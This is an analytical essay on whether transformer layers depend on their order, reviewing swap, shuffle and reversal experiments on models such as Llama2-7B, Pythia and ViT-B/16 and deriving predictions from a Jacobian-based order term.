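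Even if a block's weights reveal its depth, that doesn't prove the network depends on the order of its blocks. Later blocks might make larger updates just because they have to affect a larger residual stream. Park's network did depend on its order, since its predictions matched the original exactly only after the last swap. However, that swap removed an error of just 0.00005.

### Does training create the direction?

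Before training, a network's layers usually have weights drawn from the same random distribution, so no order is better than another. Any direction must therefore develop during training.

Garcia tested copies of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, saved at different points in training. He measured how much more damage it did to copy one layer over another than to swap the two. For neighbouring layers, this gap grew from 0.035 at the start of training to 0.263 at the end in the smaller model, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the larger one. The growth was not steady. For pairs up to three places apart, the gap was still close to zero after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

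This result shows that layers become harder to replace with each other, but not that their order becomes more important. The gap between copying and exchanging could widen even if exchanging layers became less harmful, as long as copying them became more harmful. A few pairs also account for much of the growth. In the larger model, the average gap ended at 0.403 but the median at only 0.067. The largest gap, 2.36, was at the edge of the stack and made up about a quarter of the total.

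A stronger test is to train a network so that its layers have no fixed order. The *LayerShuffle* experiments used ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer for images, and tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers started with a model already trained on the task in the normal layer order, then continued its training with the layers in random orders for up to 20 passes over the data.

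| Model | Accuracy in the original order | Accuracy in arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 82.61% | below 1% |
| After training on random orders | 75.22% | 62.77% |

The architecture can therefore work with its layers in any order, so the ordinary model's need for a fixed order comes from its training. But a model trained to work in any order is less accurate, by about 7 points in the original order and 20 in an arbitrary one. A fixed position presumably lets layers specialise in ways they otherwise could not.

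The original order still did 12 points better than an arbitrary one after the additional training. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 layers, and nothing in the random-order training favoured the original. The most likely explanation is that the earlier training left a bias toward that order, which 20 passes over the data did not erase.

*LayerShuffle* also reports that its layers changed their output depending on their position in the sequence. Giving each layer its position explicitly raised accuracy in arbitrary order by less than one point, to 63.61 percent, so the layers could already get most of the information they needed from their input. The computation can therefore have a direction through depth even when the layers have no fixed order, because each layer does the work suited to the position where it runs. Lad and colleagues saw a mild form of this adaptation to position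 in the feed-forward sublayers of the first half of ordinary language models.

The way a model learns also affects how much its later layers build on earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million weights from scratch on mathematics problems. These models used more of their depth for later steps of a calculation, unlike a Llama model that they had only fine-tuned. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found heavier use of late layers in language models that had gained layers during training and in looped models, which run the same layers several times. On a task that required tracing the values of variables, an ordinary model of the same depth came close to its best answer at an earlier layer. The independence of the second half may therefore result from how most language models learn rather than from a property of all transformers.

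### Special ends or a direction through the middle?

The collapse of the ordinary ViT-B/16 is weak evidence that the order of the middle layers matters. A random order of 12 layers keeps both the first and the last in place only once in 132 draws, so nearly every shuffled run moved at least one end layer, which can ruin a model by itself. *LayerShuffle* also tested a model trained with LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training. That model tolerated missing layers about as well as the one trained on random orders, but it failed when its layers ran in a random order. These shuffles also included the end layers, so we can't tell whether the failure came from them or from the middle.

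The looped models show how much the ends can matter. Kapl and colleagues compared three main designs that all run 24 layers:

| Design | Different layers | Tolerance of swaps in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 24 | High |
| Four layers, run six times | 4 | Much lower |
| Four layers at each end, with four between them run four times | 12 | Similar to the ordinary model |

Kapl and colleagues tested on LAMBADA and the variable-tracing task, and the ranking was the same when they swapped two-layer blocks instead of single layers. They report these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the differences.

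Surprisingly, the fully looped model does worst. Every fourth position contains the same layer, so swapping positions 10 and 14 would change nothing. Swapping positions 10 and 11 changes the layer order in only one of the six passes, to 1, 3, 2, 4, and one might expect the other five passes to make up for it.

Kapl and colleagues suspect that a model needs separate layers for taking in the text and for producing the prediction. In a fully looped model, the same four layers do both jobs and everything in between, so a swap in the middle disturbs layers that also have to handle the ends. The model with separate end layers avoids this. Its middle still loops, with the same repeating four-layer pattern in its attention sublayers, but it tolerated swaps about as well as the ordinary model, so looping itself is probably not what makes the fully looped model sensitive to swaps.

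However, the number of different layers also changed, from four to 12. Kapl and colleagues trained another model that ran 12 layers twice, with no separate ends, but did not include it in the main comparison of swaps. If that model were as fragile to swaps as the one with four different layers, the missing ends would be the more likely cause. If it were robust, the more likely cause would be the small number of different layers.

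The best evidence for a direction through the middle layers is the skipping experiment by Csordás and colleagues. The effects of skipping a layer on later layers weakened around the midpoint of the stack, far from either end. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The layers that matched best were at the same relative depth, so halfway through the small model matched halfway through the large one. The two models seem to go through similar states in a similar sequence, even though one is much deeper. But this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the residual stream in any model accumulates contributions with depth. Two models could match in this way even if the order of their middle layers were largely arbitrary.

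The account by Csordás and colleagues can also be tested on a frozen model. Sun and colleagues counted layers 3 to 30 of Llama2-7B as the middle. Reversing only layers 3 to 16 and reversing only layers 17 to 30 each invert 91 pairs, with the same displacements and jump sizes, and both leave the ends of the model in place. If the second half mostly refines the model's prediction with layers that depend little on each other, reversing layers 17 to 30 should do clearly less damage than reversing layers 3 to 16. Calvo González and colleagues shuffled every span of the same model, so their heatmap already contains the random-order version of this comparison.

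## Why would a reversed order do more damage than a random one?

Sun and colleagues suggest that a reversed order does more damage because it is less consistent with training. They note that any random order keeps at least as many pairs of layers in their trained order as reversal does. They offer this as one possible explanation and do not test it.

Reversal keeps no pair of layers in its original order, which is the fewest possible. To conclude that it does more damage than shuffling, we also have to assume that every inversion does harm and that the harms add up instead of offsetting each other. The count of pairs alone doesn't predict how large the gap should be, or even which order should do worse. The count is the same for the 24 layers of TabPFN-3, but reversing them reduced accuracy less than shuffling them did.

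The assumption can fail even with three layers that act on a single number. Layer 1 adds 1, layer 2 doubles the number, and layer 3 adds 1. Starting from 5, the six possible orders give:

| Order | Inversions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (trained) | 0 | 13 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 3 | 13 |

Reversal flips the relative order of every pair but leaves the result unchanged, while every other reordering gives a wrong result. So damage need not grow with the number of flipped pairs.

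### What a single inversion changes

Take two layers, i and j, where i came before j in training, and let x be the residual stream that enters them. In the trained order the output is x + f_i(x) + f_j(x + f_i(x)). If f_i(x) is small, layer j responds to it almost linearly:

f_j(x + f_i(x)) ≈ f_j(x) + J_j f_i(x)

J_j is the Jacobian of layer j, the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Leaving out the (x) to save space, the two orders give

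- i then j: x + f_i + f_j + J_j f_i
- j then i: x + f_i + f_j + J_i f_j

and the order term, the change in the result when j runs before i, is

c_ij = J_i f_j − J_j f_i.

Garcia uses the same expression for neighbouring layers. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove it for the attention and feed-forward sublayers inside one layer, but the algebra works for any smooth functions of the form x + f(x), including whole layers. If both updates are halved, the order term falls to a quarter of its size and the approximation error to about an eighth.

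Running the two layers in parallel and adding their outputs drops J_j f_i without replacing it. For the layers that double and triple a number, J_j f_i equals J_i f_j, so the order term is zero, but the parallel run still loses J_j f_i.

An order term can be small for several reasons. Perhaps neither layer reads what the other writes. The layers may compute nearly the same function, so that f_i ≈ f_j and J_i ≈ J_j, which Garcia thinks happens in the middle of GPT-2-Medium. Or the two products may be large and nearly equal, which he suggests for models where copying one layer over another does far more damage than swapping them.

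### Adding up a whole span

The calculation below extends the order term from one pair of layers to a span of M. It doesn't come from any of these papers, and nobody appears to have tested it.

To the same level of approximation, the output of a span run in any order is

x + (sum of all f_k) + (sum of J_b f_a over every pair in which a runs before b).

Inverting a pair of layers replaces J_j f_i with J_i f_j, which adds the order term c_ij to the output. Compared with the trained order, the output therefore shifts by the sum of the order terms of all inverted pairs. Reversal inverts every pair, so the shift is the sum of all the order terms, S. A random order inverts each pair with probability 1/2, so the average shift is S/2.

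Individual random orders scatter around that average. If V is the variance of the shift (the mean squared distance from S/2), then

mean squared shift of a random order = ‖S‖²/4 + V

squared shift of the reversed order = ‖S‖².

Which one is larger depends on how the order terms line up:

| Order terms | V | How much further reversal shifts the output than a typical random order |
|---|---|---|
| All equal, pointing the same way | Small next to ‖S‖²/4 | About 2 times |
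| At right angles to each other | ‖S‖²/4 | About 1.4 times |
| Largely cancelling | More than 3‖S‖²/4 | Less than 1 time, so shuffling is worse |

"Typical" here means the square root of the mean squared shift. In the first row, the random shift is the number of inversions times a fixed vector, and that number varies little in a wide span. The exact ratio is 1.98 for 21 layers but 1.69 for three. In the second row, each term is present half the time, so its variance is a quarter of its squared length. Those variances add up to ‖S‖²/4, so the mean squared shift is ‖S‖²/2 and the ratio is the square root of 2. This ratio doesn't depend on the sizes of the individual terms.

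The three layers that add, double and add belong in the last row. Their order terms are −1 for layers 1 and 2, 0 for layers 1 and 3, and +1 for layers 2 and 3. S is 0, but V is 2/3 because four of the six orders give an output that is off by 1.

If the order terms point even slightly in the same direction on average, the ratio is higher than in the second row. This matters for a language model even though random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. A span of 21 layers has 210 order terms. If they are equally long and the average cosine similarity between them is only 0.01, the ratio rises from 1.41 to about 1.73.

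For small shifts, the KL divergence from the intact model grows roughly with the square of the shift, since it is zero at no shift and can't be negative. Reversal should then do about four times as much damage as shuffling if the order terms align, and twice as much if they are at right angles. Calvo González and colleagues raised the perplexity of Llama2-7B from 6.2 to 9.1 by shuffling layers 15 to 25. If the increase in loss follows the same square law, reversing those eleven layers should give a perplexity of about 13 if the order terms are at right angles, and about 27 if they are equal and aligned. A perplexity below 9.1 would mean that the order terms largely cancel. Testing this would take one run per text sample on a model that anyone can download.

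The same expansion is consistent with Sun and colleagues' ranking of their other alterations. Skipping a span of layers removes the updates f_k, and averaging parallel layers removes most of each update, whereas reordering changes only the smaller products of Jacobians and updates.

### Are the updates small enough?

Adding up pairs ignores longer chains. If layer a runs before b and b before c, the output also contains J_c J_b f_a, which is c's response to b's response to a. Suppose each extra link in a chain multiplies its contribution by a factor r, and the contributions all point the same way. In a span of M layers, the triples then contribute (M − 2) × r / 3 times as much as the pairs, which is 3r for 11 layers and 6.3r for 21. Ignoring everything beyond pairs is therefore safe only if r is well below a third for 11 layers, and smaller still for a wider span.

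Garcia measured something related to r. For each layer of GPT-2-Medium and Pythia-410M, which both have 24 layers, he estimated the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change in its input. He averaged it over ten prompts:

| Layers (counting from 0) | GPT-2-Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 6 to 12 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
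| 14 to 20 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 1.3 to 6.5 |
| 23 | 2.2 | 12.3 |

In GPT-2-Medium, only layer 20 had a norm below 1 on every prompt, and in Pythia-410M no layer did. By this measure, the updates in most layers aren't small enough to guarantee that the approximation holds.

However, the spectral norm is a worst case because it measures stretching only in the direction that a layer stretches most, and another layer's update may point elsewhere. Garcia's results suggest that the norm predicts damage poorly. Among neighbouring layers of Pythia-410M, the pair that tolerated copying best was layers 20 and 21, with norms of 4.5 and 9.8. The relevant r is the factor by which layers stretch each other's actual updates, which Garcia doesn't report.

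The difference between the two models may still be meaningful. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report that Mistral-7B closely follows Llama2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B is less robust to their alterations, especially to changes in layer order. If the larger Pythia model also has late layers that stretch strongly, its order terms would be larger. Pythia's design may also contribute. In Llama2 and Mistral, the feed-forward sublayer uses the output of the attention sublayer in the same layer, and reordering whole layers preserves this dependence. Pythia's sublayers run in parallel, so each can only use the output of other layers, and reordering can disturb all of those dependences.

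### Chains of layers that stay in order

The prediction from counting pairs also changes when longer chains of layers are considered. Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as many paths along which data flows. Each path enters some blocks and skips the others, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Reordering the blocks removes some of these paths and creates others that the network did not have during training.

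A path through k particular layers keeps its trained order in one of the k! ways those layers can be arranged. For a span of 11 layers this gives:

| Layers in the chain | Chains in the trained model | Share kept by a random order | Chains kept, on average | Chains kept by the reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 1/2 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 165 | 1/6 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 330 | 1/24 | 13.75 | 0 |
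| 5 | 462 | 1/120 | 3.85 | 0 |

Both orders keep the paths that go through only one of the middle layers and the path that skips them all. Reversal keeps no others, so by this measure it is the worst possible order. A random order keeps on average half of the paths through two layers but only one in 120 of the paths through five, so it is not much better for long paths.

The gap between shuffling and reversal therefore mostly reflects short dependencies. If a task needs long chains of layers, each building on the last, shuffling destroys almost as much of the necessary structure as reversal does, so both should hurt performance by similar amounts. Sun and colleagues found that mathematics suffered most under most of their alterations. A narrow gap between the two orders in mathematics would not show that order is unimportant there, because long chains would also produce one.

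A layer might need two earlier layers to have run, in either order, for example to combine two facts they wrote separately. A random order places it after both one time in three, compared with one time in six for a chain of three layers that must run in sequence.

It is unclear how much the long chains matter. Veit and colleagues sampled paths through a trained image classifier and measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, reached the input along each path. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path, and in a 110-layer network most of it came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep. If transformers behave similarly, training mostly shapes the shorter chains, and the pair count is a better approximation than the number of long chains suggests. But 10 to 34 layers is about 5 to 17 blocks, so even these paths are much longer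 than pairs. Gradient also measures how a path affects training, not how much the finished network relies on it.

### Other reasons why reversal might be worse

Another possible explanation is that a misplaced layer does damage because it receives a stream from the wrong depth, regardless of which particular layers have run. A layer trained near the end of the span normally receives a stream that many layers have already modified, but in a reversed order it receives one that few have. If damage is proportional to the square of the distance from a layer's trained position, the average squared distance in a span of M layers is (M² − 1)/6 for a random order and (M² − 1)/3 for the reversed order. Reversal would then do exactly twice as much damage, the same ratio as when the order terms are at right angles.

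If the damage depends instead on the size of the jumps between consecutive layers, a random order does more damage than a reversed one, because the reversed order has only two large jumps, one into the span and one out of it.

The size of the updates could also matter. Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs grow with depth, so reversal runs the layers with the largest updates first, and every other layer in the span then reads the result. Mudarisov and colleagues explain that layers normalise their input, so they mostly read the stream's direction, and an update turns a long stream less than a short one. For example, if a late layer adds a vector of length 15 at right angles to a stream of length 100, the stream turns by about 9 degrees. If the same layer runs early and adds the same vector to a stream of length 20, the stream turns by about 37 degrees.

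Mudarisov and colleagues tested how much direction matters in six language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They split each feed-forward output into a part along the stream, which changes only its length, and a part at right angles to it, which turns it. The models retained most of their quality with only the turning part, but keeping only the part along the stream was about as bad as removing the feed-forward sublayers.

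Nearly all the damage might come from inverting a few essential pairs of layers. Reversal inverts all of these pairs, and a random order inverts each one half of the time. If the damage from each inversion adds up, shuffling does half as much damage as reversal on average. If a single inversion is enough to ruin the model, the difference shrinks quickly as the number of essential pairs grows. With three essential pairs that share no layers, only one random order in eight leaves all three intact, so shuffling does seven-eighths as much damage as reversal on average.

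Dependencies inside single layers are uneven. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward output changes when its input lacks the attention output of the same layer. They also ran the attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel in some of GPT-2-large's 36 layers. Altering 18 of the least sensitive layers raised the loss by 0.02, while altering four of the most sensitive ones raised it by 0.29. Csordás and colleagues found scattered pairs of strongly linked layers, which suggests that dependencies between layers are uneven too.

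### What each explanation predicts

Eight layers split into two blocks of four are enough to compare the explanations. The damage values in the table are scaled so that randomly shuffling all eight layers causes an average damage of 1. For the explanations based on pairs, the order terms are at right angles to each other and damage grows with the square of the shift.

| What determines the damage | Full reversal | Blocks swapped | Each block reversed in place |
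|---|---|---|---|
| Every inversion counts equally | 2 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Inversions between neighbours count most (damage falls as 1/distance) | 2 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| Inversions count more when the later layer has a larger update (its length doubles across the span) | 2 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Squared distance from the trained position | 2 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| One essential pair | 2 | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Size of the jumps between consecutive layers | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

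Five of the six rows give the same figure for full reversal. Reversal damages Llama2-7B more than shuffling does, so this result counts against the last row, but even an exact measurement of the gap couldn't distinguish between the others. The TabPFN-3 result fits the last row, but it would also fit order terms that largely cancel.

The two block conditions distinguish between the explanations better. If one pair of layers is essential, the damage depends on whether both are in the same block, so moving the boundary between the blocks would change the damage abruptly.

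Until someone runs these conditions on a frozen model, Garcia's exchanges provide a partial check, because the explanations make different predictions about how fast the damage grows with distance. The measured rows below use his ratios of exchange damage to copying damage, which are averages for Qwen3-8B and medians for the two small models that he trained from scratch, one with rotary and one with learned position encodings. Each row is scaled so that neighbouring layers score 1:

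| | Two places apart | Three places | Four places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, every inversion counts equally | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Predicted, neighbours count most | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Predicted, squared distance from trained position | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B (two sets of averages) | 1.8 to 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.6 | |
| Small model, rotary positions | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Small model, learned positions | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

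The measured values grow more slowly than most of the predictions and come closest to the row that gives neighbours the most weight. For the squared-distance prediction to be right, copying would have to do about three to five times as much damage at a distance of three places as at one. That is possible, and Garcia's separate measurements of the damage from every exchange would settle it.

The close match for the small model with rotary positions is probably partly luck. Its exchanges did too much damage for the square law to apply, and the 1/distance decline is only a simple example. Garcia's statement that exchanging two layers never did more damage than copying does not hold for these models, where the median ratios of exchange damage to copying damage are between 1.16 and 1.44 at three and four places apart.

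Calvo González and colleagues also found, when they ran layers in parallel, that breaking links between neighbouring layers did the most harm per link. If that carries over to reordering, reversing the layers within blocks should do more damage than swapping whole blocks.

The scores of individual random orders would also help show how the damage is spread across pairs of layers. If all 210 pairs in a span of 21 layers count equally, damage is proportional to the number of pairs out of order and varies by only about 16 percent from one random order to the next. If swapping one essential pair causes all the damage, about half of the random orders should leave the model unharmed and the other half should do as much damage as the reversal.
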